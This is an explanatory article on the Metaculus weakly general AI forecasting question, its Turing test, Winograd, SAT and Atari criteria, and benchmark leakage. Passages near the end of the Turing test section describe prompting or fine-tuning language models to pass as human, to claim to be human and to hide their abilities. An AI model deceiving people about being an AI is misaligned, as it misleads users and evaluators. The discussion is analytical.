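# Tests for weakly general AI: the Turing, Winograd, SAT and Atari criteria and their limits on training data

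## The forecasting question that defines weakly general AI

Weakly general AI is a term from a forecasting question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the odds and dates of future events. It means a single software system that can pass four tests: a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human, a set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college admissions exam), and the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Since January 2020, forecasters have been estimating when the public will first hear of such a system. People often quote the resulting date as a forecast of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an older and looser term for a machine with the all-round reasoning ability of a person.

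Two of the tests were written with limits on training data. For the SAT, the data had to include fewer than ten past exams, a condition Metaculus has since dropped. For the Atari game, the system must learn from less than 100 hours of play. To apply such limits, a judge needs to know how the system acquired a skill, not just whether it has it, and outsiders can seldom check how a system was trained.

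### Why a forecast needs a test

The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre founded Metaculus in 2015 with Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright. Users propose questions, which the site opens to everyone after moderation. Forecasters enter a probability for a yes-or-no question and spread probability over a range of years for a question about a date. Metaculus combines these entries into a community prediction and awards points for accuracy.

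Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a scoring rule as a function that takes a prediction and an outcome and returns a number. The simplest rule gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to the correct outcome, but it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance and enters the probability q can expect a score of 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q, which is highest at q = 1. Statisticians prefer "proper" rules, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. One such rule uses the logarithm of the probability, so the expected score becomes 0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q), which peaks at q = 0.8. Both rules require someone to determine what actually happened.

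A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when and how it settles. These are easy to write for an election, but the meaning of a question about "general AI" depends almost entirely on them. Andy Matuschak, in his public notes on the subject, calls AGI "an essentially ambiguous term" and holds that any forecast must be relative to a particular definition. He regards GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, as a weak, slow and amnesiac AGI, but notes that Metaculus has stronger criteria even for weak AGI. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about GPT-4 and still disagree on whether AGI had arrived.

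The same looseness may explain part of the spread in older expert surveys. The question's background section cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth put that point at 2100 or later. Part of that gap is real disagreement about the pace of research, but respondents may also have disagreed about what would count, and the numbers alone don't show how much each contributed.

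Concrete tests fix this, but they may not measure what the question is meant to capture. The essay *types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question "misaligned" when its literal wording diverges from its intent. On this account, a proxy is fine if it gives substantial information about what people care about. Credible media reports are a good proxy for the winner of a presidential election because they are rarely wrong about it. It is far less clear that an SAT score and a video game are good proxies for general intelligence, and most of the disputes about the Metaculus question are about whether they are.

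### From "artificial general intelligence" to "weakly general AI"

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened on 18 January 2020 and was set to close on 1 January 2200. The question's page gives only its author's first name, but he is almost certainly Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded Metaculus, because the author writes as part of a "we" that puts questions to "the Metaculus community". His identity matters a little because the author has a vote if people disagree about the outcome, and Aguirre is actively involved in the debate over AI. He runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argued for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence.

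The Metaculus question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. An undated copy preserves the original wording, in which the author set out to define "an artificial general intelligence". He acknowledged that AGI is hard to define precisely, and he wanted a definition closer to established benchmarks than the one in a separate question about human-machine parity. He added that his version set "an arguably somewhat lower bar", though the title did not mention this.

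Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), in a copy from March 2023, keeps the question's opening date but omits the passage about defining AGI and replaces "an artificial general intelligence" with "AI system". The four criteria are the same word for word, so forecasts from before and after the name change concern the same event.

The renaming probably happened between July 2020 and January 2023. In July 2020, a related Metaculus question, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), still had "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title. The new title appears in January 2023 in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023), a post on the futurist site Lifeboat.

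The most likely reason for the change is that the old title overstated what the question tested. Before the change, readers pointed out in online discussions that a system could do all four tasks and still be unable to automate all human work, and one commenter thought it unclear what share of the forecasters had read the fine print. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, a title should match the resolution conditions and not mislead readers about how the question might resolve. The new title comes closer to meeting that rule, but it did not change how people talk. Within months, Leong (2023) used the dropped abbreviation in the headline *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*.

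By June 2022, 497 people had entered 1,540 predictions on the question, according to Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*. The number of forecasters had grown to about 1,700 by October 2025, according to a copy of the question's page from that month.

### The four criteria

In the original text, one system has to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test (a conversation with judges who try to identify the machine) "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", an award from a discontinued chatbot contest;
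- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of ambiguous pronouns, or on a comparable set of questions on which humans reach 90%;
- score at the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

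One of the two clauses framing the list describes all four tasks as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". This clause indicates the intended level, that of an ordinary educated person rather than an expert, and is not a fifth test. It slightly overstates how easy the tasks are. By definition, three-quarters of the students who sit the SAT score below the 75th percentile, and many graduates would have to revise to reach it.

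The other clause requires the system to be "unified", meaning integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. This is meant to rule out four specialist programs bundled behind a single menu. That was a real worry in 2020, because engineers built most game-playing programs and most language programs separately, each for one job.

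In its *Question Approval Checklist*, Metaculus reminds its moderators that "every term in the resolution criteria is significant". In the list above, "reliably", "robust", "full" and "equivalent of" each set a condition, and a system can reach the required score on a test while failing one of these conditions.

### How the question settles

The question can be settled by a direct demonstration of a system that meets the four criteria. It can also be settled by a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system is able to meet them, without a public test. If people contest the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. In the original text, this vote only resolves disputes about a demonstration or statement, though summaries sometimes present it as a third way to settle the question.

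The settlement date is the first day on which a talk, paper, press release or other public report described the system and its capabilities, even if the panel rules later. If the panel ruled in 2028 that a system first described in a 2026 paper had met the criteria all along, the question would settle in 2026. If a laboratory kept a qualifying system private for a year before reporting it, the settlement date would still be the date of the report.

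Relying on the developers' statement fits poorly with another Metaculus convention. In its approval checklist, Metaculus separates questions about what a source does (when will the World Health Organization announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic?) from questions about what is true (will 2021 be the hottest year on record?), and by default it assumes that a question is about what is true. The weakly general AI question mixes the two, because forecasters want to know whether a system has the abilities, but a company's announcement can settle the question. For the limits on training data, there may be no better evidence, because the developers are often the only people who know what the system was trained on.

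Metaculus also hosts a harder companion question, on the "first general AI system". Anyone quoting a "Metaculus AGI date" needs to know which of the two questions it came from. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which mirrors the companion on another forecasting site, reproduces its criteria. The Turing test lasts two hours, the participants can exchange images and audio as well as text, and the judges ask difficult questions intended to expose the machine. The system must have robotic abilities good enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions. It must average 90% on a large set of exam questions from many academic fields, with at least 75% in every field. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, submitting only one program for each. The human standard changes too, from tasks that are easy for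 a typical graduate to tasks that "at least some humans" can complete. In the companion, a vote of the author and two experts really is a third way to settle the question, and whichever of the three comes first decides. The companion's text has been edited, as the easier question's has. In a copy of February 2026, Metaculus' *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* keeps the average of 90% but no longer requires 75% in every field, so a system weak in one subject could make up for it in others.

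### How the systems under test learn

Understanding the limits on training data requires some idea of how modern AI systems acquire their skills. Most of the candidates today are *language models*, large mathematical functions that take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text produces whole sentences. A model's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them.

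In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. It does this by lowering the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the text, where xₜ is the token at position t. *Fine-tuning* continues the process on a smaller, more selective collection, such as questions with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries something, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, without developers supplying an example answer. The score might come from a video game or from checking the final answer to a mathematics problem.

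*Training data* here means everything developers fit the parameters to at any of these stages, from web pages to practice problems to hours of game play. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare systems. *Leakage*, or contamination, is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training data. It can happen without dishonesty, because past SAT papers circulate online with their answer keys, and a program that gathers billions of web pages will pick some up unless somebody filters them out.

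Leakage is a problem because of how pretraining works. If a page contains an exam question followed by its answer, a model can lower its training loss either by learning a method for solving the problem or by memorising that answer. An examiner cannot tell which it has done from a correct response to that question alone. Human students can memorise past papers too, but few get through more than a handful, and none has read most of the public web.

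## The Turing test criterion: what the Loebner Silver standard requires

The Turing test is the only one of the four criteria without a fixed set of questions. The judges make up their questions as they go, so a developer can't train on them, and the Metaculus question sets no limit on training data for this criterion. The test's difficulty depends on how long the organisers give the judges, how much the judges know about AI, and how many of them the system has to fool. The question's author left those details to the Loebner Prize, which had already held its last contest when the question opened.

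### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in a 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He started from a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room. The interrogator tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version most people now think of, the interrogator talks to a human and a computer and has to identify which is the computer.

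Shieber (1994) explains the reasoning behind the test in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. People already treat conversation as good evidence that other people are intelligent, so the same evidence should count for a machine whose conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. Under this argument, passing is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, as Turing noted. A highly capable machine could still fail because it doesn't talk like a person.

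Turing also predicted that by 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the computer correctly after five minutes. He was forecasting how far machines would have come by then, but many people have since treated the figure as the pass mark. TechNewsWorld, for instance, reported in 2008 that a computer passes by convincing 30% of the judges. A machine that interrogators identify correctly 70% of the time is still fairly easy to tell from a human, since random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

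### The Loebner finals

Hugh Loebner funded the Loebner Prize, a contest first held in 1991. Each year the most human-like program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. According to *The Loebner Prize in Artificial Intelligence*, the contest's home page, the winner only had to be better than that year's other entries. The silver medal and $25,000 were for a program that passed a text-only Turing test, and the gold medal and $100,000 were for one that could also handle sound and images. No program ever won silver or gold.

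Entrants first had to pass a selection round with no live conversation. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) reproduces 11 programs' answers to the same list of questions, with a score for each answer. (AISB is the British AI society that ran the contest from 2014.) When asked whether it consented to a recording of the conversation, one program replied "really, tell me more" and scored zero.

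From 2010 to 2018, the final had four judges, four programs and four human volunteers, known as confederates. In each round, each judge used two chat windows to question a program and a confederate for 25 minutes, without knowing which was which. The judge then said which was the computer and moved on to another pair. After four rounds, every judge had questioned every program and every confederate, so each program had been questioned for a total of 100 minutes. The judges also ranked the programs to decide the bronze medal.

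A judge at the 2014 Loebner final recalled in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?* that there were no rules about what to discuss. BBC correspondent Rory Cellan-Jones, who judged the next year's final, asked about the slugs in his garden, bread and *The Great British Bake Off* (BBC, 2015). In one round, one respondent said it really enjoyed the programme, while the other, after some pressing, said "I sometimes question what it is to be a human". Halfway through, Cellan-Jones wrote that spotting the bots had been much easier than he had imagined.

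Programs of that era rarely came close to fooling anyone. At the 2011 final, no program fooled any judge, according to the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011). A junior panel of schoolchildren, with only ten minutes per round, also identified the machine every time.

### Two judges or three

Most accounts, including the International Herald Tribune in 2001 and TechNewsWorld in 2008, say that a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. But a judge who wrote about the 2014 final put the threshold at three of the four judges, which would fit a rule requiring more than half. The BBC gave fooling half the judges as the requirement for the $100,000 prize instead. The University of Exeter's page lists the silver medal as "at risk" in 2011 but doesn't say what a program had to do to win it. More sources support half, but a panel settling the Metaculus question would have to choose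 a threshold.

The choice matters a lot with only four judges. Suppose a program imitates people so well that each judge can do no better than guess, and so picks it as the human with probability 1/2. If the judges decide independently, there are 16 equally likely outcomes. In one of them the program fools nobody, and in four it fools exactly one judge. The chance of fooling at least two is therefore

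1 − 1/16 − 4/16 = 11/16, or about 69%.

The chance of fooling at least three judges is 5/16, or about 31%. A perfect imitator would miss the silver medal in nearly a third of finals under the more lenient rule and in more than two-thirds under the stricter one. The chance that some program would win silver also depended on how many good programs entered. With four perfect imitators in the same final, the chance that at least one would win under the lenient rule is 1 − (5/16)⁴, or about 99%.

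### What the end of the prize left undefined

The 2018 Loebner Prize final was the last in which judges compared programs with hidden humans. According to Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019), the 2019 contest was part of a public event with 17 chatbots on show. Visitors knew they were talking to machines. The organisers then discontinued the prize.

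Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened in September, and the site resolved it as "Ambiguous" about a month later. The weakly general AI question avoids this problem because it requires a test "of the type" that would win the medal, which a different organiser could run. However, it doesn't specify which year's contest to copy. Judges had about seven minutes with each program in 1991 and five minutes per round in 2008. A five-minute test would match the 2008 final in length, but the 2018 final is a more natural model for a question written in 2020.

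Metaculus administrators noted that judges in past contests had asked Winograd schema questions, and they interpreted the criterion as "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges". In an adversarial test, the judges actively try to expose the machine. This interpretation rules out a casual chat with members of the public who know nothing about AI, but it doesn't set the test's length or a passing threshold.

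"Reasonably well informed" is a fair description of the Loebner panels. The 2011 panel included a professor of AI and robotics and a specialist in knowledge representation, but the other two judges were journalists. The 2014 panel included two computer scientists and James May, a presenter of the motoring programme *Top Gear*. The 1991 organisers had gone further by deliberately choosing judges with no special expertise in computer science. People sometimes remember the panels as more expert than they were. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), for example, describes the contest as one in which programs tried to fool a panel of expert judges.

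### Why adversarial questioning is hard to survive

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that this criterion is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can aim questions at any weak point in a program. An exam's pass mark allows for mistakes, so a system can get one Winograd schema in ten wrong and still meet that criterion, even if all its errors are of the same kind. A judge who noticed such a pattern could keep asking questions that exploit it.

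A longer test makes the program more likely to be detected. Suppose each question has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance of going undetected through n independent questions is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 85% for eight questions but only 36% for fifty. This simple model probably overestimates the program's chances, because a good judge bases later questions on what the earlier answers revealed.

The post's author also found that two minutes of questioning by an unpractised judge could typically separate a human from a bot, but this claim holds up less well. In 2023, *Human or Not*, a large public online game, had players chat briefly with a partner and guess whether it was a person or a language model. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports that players talking to a bot guessed correctly only 60% of the time, and that players mistook 27% of the real humans for bots. These results suggest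 that short tests with untrained judges are fairly easy to pass, but they are weak evidence about what an informed judge could do in 25 minutes.

### The five-minute test that language models passed

The best-known result since then also comes from a short test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with two "witnesses" at once, a human and an AI system, then chose which was human. This three-party design has a natural benchmark, since interrogators who can't tell the difference should pick the machine half the time. In *Human or Not*, each player had only one partner, so there was no such benchmark, and the bots' 40% success rate has to be compared with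 the 73% that humans achieved.

Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that matches patterns in what the user types and fills in stock replies. They used two kinds of prompt, the instructions a language model receives before a conversation. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. In the other, they also told it to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

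Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73% of games. They chose LLaMa with the persona in 56%, a rate not significantly different from chance. Without the persona, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. Interrogators chose GPT-4o, which was tested only with the basic prompt, in 21% of games, slightly below ELIZA's 23%.

Nearly a quarter of the time, interrogators judged ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, to be the human instead of the real person, which is a reason for caution about the test conditions. The median game had only eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes, which left little room to follow up on a suspicious answer.

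GPT-4.5 did better under Turing's own standard of five minutes of questioning than he had predicted for 2000. A reader in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* accepted this and decided to stop saying AI hadn't passed, but still thought the stricter version in the Metaculus forecast was useful. That seems right, because the paper establishes that a language model can pass a standard form of the test, and the Loebner Silver standard is a harder form.

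### What "reliably" can mean

The table below estimates each system's chance of fooling at least two of the four judges in a Loebner final, assuming the same success rate as in the five-minute games. If a system fools each judge with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³. The figures also assume that the judges are independent and no better than Jones and Bergen's interrogators. Loebner judges with 25 minutes would probably do better, so the percentages for the language models are likely too high.

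| System | Chosen as the human | Fools at least two of four | Fools at least three of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator | 50% | 69% | 31% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 94% | 70% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 77% | 41% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 38% | 49% | 16% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | 45% | 14% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | 20% | 3% |

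A single final is therefore very weak evidence. With judges like these, ELIZA would win a silver medal almost one time in four. The Metaculus question requires that a system "reliably" pass, to guard against flukes, but that word is hard to apply to a contest with this much luck in it. If "reliably" means winning 95% of finals under the two-judge rule, the system must fool each judge about 75% of the time. Judges would have to find it considerably more convincing than actual people, so even a perfect imitator would fail.

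A larger panel doesn't solve the problem if the threshold stays at half. With 100 judges, a perfect imitator would fool at least 50 of them only about 54% of the time, because its expected score equals the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 40 judges would raise its chance of passing to about 98%. Under a sensible reading of "reliably", the test would therefore use many conversations and require the system to come within a stated margin of 50%. The question includes no such margin, so the author and his two experts might have to pick one if a result were disputed.

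### Tests closer to the Loebner format

The result of a Turing test can depend on how the test is run as well as on the model. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes an experiment that gave identical models two versions of the test, and an off-the-shelf language model could pass the simple version but failed the "enhanced" one. In the enhanced version, participants talked to a human and a machine side by side, and the researchers also changed the length of the conversation and the choice of participants. The researchers considered the side-by-side chat the most significant difference, but the experiment can't establish how much each change contributed because several were made together.

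Jones and Bergen also used side-by-side conversations, but GPT-4.5 succeeded in their test. The persona probably accounts for much of the difference. Without it, their interrogators also picked out the language models more often than not.

Both experiments used paired conversations, as the Loebner finals did, but their participants had less reason to try hard. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were students earning course credit and online workers earning a fee, and they had a fifth of the time that Loebner judges had. The Loebner judges also had an audience, which in 2014 included a Sky News crew in the room and people around the world watching online. The human witnesses' effort also matters because interrogators compare the machine with them. A bored student who types one-word answers makes a chatbot look better, whereas a Loebner confederate had come to the contest to play the human.

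Forecasters have treated longer tests as a separate milestone. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had a community estimate of 60% from 791 forecasters in a copy from December 2024, when the question had closed but not yet resolved. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median date of 10 May 2029 in a copy from October 2025. The same copy gave an 85% chance that before 2030 an AI would pass the test that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on, in which judges interview each candidate for two hours.

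### Why a capable assistant can fail

Commercial chatbots start at a disadvantage because their developers train them to be honest and useful assistants. One of the stock questions in the Loebner selection round was "Are you a human or a computer?" An assistant that truthfully says it is an AI loses at once, however intelligent the rest of its conversation is.

Refusals are almost as revealing. To make assistants safer, developers train them to decline certain requests, such as writing abuse or explaining how to do something dangerous. A person might also decline, but would more likely laugh, change the subject or ask why the judge wanted to know. A judge who recognises an assistant's polite, standard refusal can identify the machine without finding a gap in its reasoning.

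Too much knowledge can also count against a system. Steve Worswick, who wrote the five-time Loebner winner Mitsuku, pointed out that giving Norway's exact population wouldn't seem very human, whereas answering "no idea" would. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* quotes him and suggests that developers could fix this fairly easily with fine-tuning or a better prompt, but that an unmodified model would fail. Overly correct writing can cause the same problem. A reader following the 2015 final wrote to the BBC that the bots' punctuation and grammar were too perfect for an age of instant messaging.

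Presentation can have a large effect on a model's success rate. In Jones and Bergen's results, adding a persona to the prompt raised GPT-4.5's rate from 36% to 73% without changing its parameters. Even the basic prompt included an instruction to pass as human, so an assistant without one would presumably do worse than 36%.

This makes it unclear what counts as the same system under the Metaculus question, which requires a single unified system. Adding a persona through a prompt leaves the model unchanged, but fine-tuning it to claim to be human, dodge difficult questions and make typing errors produces a different version. That version, trained to hide its abilities, would also have to solve SAT problems and explain its reasoning. A developer could probably make one model do both, but a company that sells honest assistants has little to gain by announcing that one of them reliably passes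 for a person.

### Imitation and intelligence

A test that a system can fail by knowing too much and pass by making typing errors may measure imitation more than intelligence. Shieber, a referee at the first Loebner contest, saw an extreme case of this. The organisers had judged that no program could pass as human in an open conversation, so they confined each one to a single topic and barred the judges from using "trickery or guile". Joseph Weintraub, who wrote the winning program, chose "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so its irrelevant replies could pass as whimsy. Five of the ten judges classed it as human.

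The rules made the program almost impossible to expose. Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed it, and Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. The referees had discussed that technique the night before, and it broke the rules. His next suggestion, asking the same question several times, also broke the rules. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a confederate who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them thought no human could know that much about Shakespeare.

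Shieber concluded that the prize rewarded simple tricks. He compared it to an annual prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day, which a man with springs on his shoes would have won. With another contest only a year away, everyone would have built bigger springs instead of doing the slow research that leads to a wing. In *Why a Loebner Prize*, Loebner answered that his main purpose had been to develop the Turing test, which philosophers and scientists had discussed for decades but never tried to run. In a 2003 letter to Salon, he made a more modest claim for the test, calling it "one measure of intelligence".

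The philosopher Ned Block, also a referee in 1991, raised another objection, which applies even to a well-run contest. He argued that a test based only on fooling people is a poor test of intelligence, since people are easy to fool. The usual reply is that they are much harder to fool when they can ask whatever they like. A reader argued in a letter to Salon (2003) that the Turing test is meant to be so severe that an unintelligent machine has almost no chance of passing, and that Loebner's loose conditions removed that severity. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* similarly argues that a language model would need human-level intelligence across many kinds of task to succeed in a well-designed test.

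The contest's history mostly supports the reply. Weintraub's program fooled half the judges in 1991, which would have been enough for silver under the usual account of the rules. The organisers lifted the restrictions on conversation in 1995. In 2008, with five-minute conversations, the best program fooled a quarter of the judges, and in 2011, with 25-minute rounds, no program fooled any judge. Over those twenty years, the judges gained more freedom and, by the end, more time, while the programs did not get worse.

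Tougher questioning does not help a capable machine that fails because it seems inhuman, and may make it more likely to fail, because an informed judge knows to look for refusals and encyclopaedic answers. A pass under the Loebner Silver standard would be much stronger evidence of general ability than a pass in a five-minute test, but a failure could come from a real weakness or from an honest answer to "Are you a human or a computer?"

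## The Winograd schema criterion

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test. Contests like the Loebner Prize had shown how hard it is to judge a conversation, and Levesque wanted a test that anyone could mark and that was hard to game. The Metaculus question includes both tests, and it names a later dataset, WinoGrande, as an example of the "robust version" on which a system must score at least 90%.

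### One word that changes the answer

A Winograd schema is a sentence whose ambiguous pronoun changes its referent when one word is changed. This pair from Levesque's original paper is the standard example:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second "it" is the suitcase. The examiner picks one of the two at random and asks what is too large, or too small. People answer without effort because they know how objects fit into containers. The schema is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis had a similar pair about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it.

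*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why changing one word was meant to defeat word statistics. A program that always picks the noun closest to the pronoun will pick the suitcase both times, so it gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The same happens with any cue that ignores the changed word, such as word order or how often people write about trophies. If the test uses one sentence chosen at random from each pair, a program that relies on such cues has an expected score of exactly 50%.

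The changed word can still reveal the answer by itself. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can choose the racecar simply because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Levesque's rules excluded pairs like this, as well as pairs in which only one noun could fit the description, as when women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant.

Sentences that obey all the rules are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection in the summer of 2010, managed about three pairs an hour. He and his colleagues gave up on a pair saying that Tom's books are full of mistakes and that "some of them" are quite foolish or quite worthless. The problem was that "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". The version that most researchers use has only 273 sentences, and some of those break the rules. A later analysis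 found 37 that a program could solve from word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed, so the program only has to associate "repaired" with roofs and "removed" with trees.

### Building WinoGrande

By 2019, language models were scoring around 90% on variants of the original set. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that the models were exploiting patterns the question writers had left in by accident. For *WinoGrande*, they built a much larger set and used an algorithm to remove such patterns.

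Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the sentences in pairs, about either social situations or physical objects. To keep the topics varied, each pair had to include a word from a randomly chosen how-to article. This produced 77,000 questions. Three other workers then checked each question. The researchers kept it if most of these workers chose the intended answer, they agreed that it was unambiguous, and the words around the pronoun didn't give the answer away. About 53,000 questions passed.

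The filtering algorithm, AfLite, looks for patterns that a human checker would miss:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on 6,000 of the questions and discard them. Use the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question.
2. Pick 10,000 questions at random. Train a linear classifier, which does little more than add up the numbers with different weights, to predict from an embedding whether the first or the second option is correct. Have it predict the answers to all the other questions.
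3. Repeat step 2 with new random samples until there are 64 classifiers.
4. Score each question by the share of correct predictions it received from classifiers that had not trained on it.
5. Remove the questions with the highest scores, up to 500 at a time, as long as they score at least 75%.
6. Go back to step 2 with the remaining questions. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500 or when the set has shrunk to 10,000.

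A weighted sum of embedding values can't work out whether a trophy fits in a suitcase. If it predicts the answers to questions it has never seen, the embeddings probably contain a shortcut. AfLite removed a pair about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". A program can solve it by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey liked. AfLite kept a pair in which Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time (in the other sentence, more time) to get ready for school.

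This reasoning has a gap, because the embeddings come from a model that was already trained on the task. Some of the embeddings may reflect a sound understanding of the sentence, and AfLite would remove those questions too. The filter is also specific to RoBERTa, and Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* that the remaining questions may be difficult for that model alone.

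The filtered set has 12,282 questions: 9,248 for training, 1,267 for validation (checking a model during development) and 1,767 for testing. The researchers kept the test answers private. They also put the rejected questions into a larger training set of about 41,000, which is why people usually give WinoGrande's size as 44,000.

The human score of 94.0% on the test is for the majority vote of three workers. If each worker independently answers correctly with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which equals 0.94 when p is about 0.85. The workers probably got some of the same questions wrong, so a typical individual's score was likely between 85% and 94%. An average worker could therefore fall short of the 90% pass mark.

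Filtering also broke up many pairs, because AfLite can remove one sentence and leave its twin. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of questions without a twin at about a third, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Without the twin, a crude cue is no longer guaranteed to score 50%. If a cue points to the same option in both sentences, AfLite will tend to remove the sentence where that option is right and keep the one where it is wrong.

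### Scores on the two sets

Researchers have held the challenge as a contest only once, on 11 July 2016 at IJCAI, a major AI conference, according to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. The best of the six systems scored 58% in a qualifying round, which used 60 ambiguous pronouns from published texts rather than Winograd schemas. Most entrants had programmed in the specific knowledge needed for the published examples, and their systems did no better than chance on new ones.

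The table keeps the original 273 sentences apart from WinoGrande, since reports of a "Winograd" score often don't say which set it came from.

| System | Original set | WinoGrande | Practice on similar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based web search (2018) | 57.1% | 49.6% | None |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 90.1% | 79.1% | About 41,000 WinoGrande questions |
| GPT-3 (2020), best result | 89.7% | 77.7% | At most a few examples in the prompt |
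| UNICORN (2021) | – | 91.3% | WinoGrande and related tasks |
| GPT-4 (2023) | – | 87.5% | A few examples in the prompt |
| Humans | 92–97% | 94.0% | – |

The human range for the original set comes from two studies. A third found only 86.5% but didn't describe its method.

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, did not meet this criterion, though people often claim it did. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, reports scores on the original set of 88.3% with no examples in the prompt, 89.7% with one and 88.6% with several. The highest score corresponds to 245 correct answers out of 273, one short of the 90% pass mark, which may be why people say it passed. But the criterion names WinoGrande, on which GPT-3 scored 70.2%, 73.2% and 77.7% in the same three settings, at least 12 points too low.

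GPT-3's score on the original set may also benefit from leakage. *Experience and Prediction* (2023) reports that 45% of the schemas were in GPT-3's training data, and that performance was 2.6% lower on the clean ones. OpenAI judged the effect small. But the clean subset has only about 150 sentences, and chance alone would typically shift a score on so few by two or three points, so the comparison can't show whether leakage made no difference or a moderate one.

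GPT-4 came closer. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) quotes its WinoGrande score from OpenAI's report as 87.5%. On a test of this size, that is about three standard errors below 90%, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. UNICORN, a version of the language model T5 fine-tuned on WinoGrande and other common-sense tasks, had already passed 90% by 2021. It handles only text, so it could not have attempted the Atari game or read an SAT paper from images.

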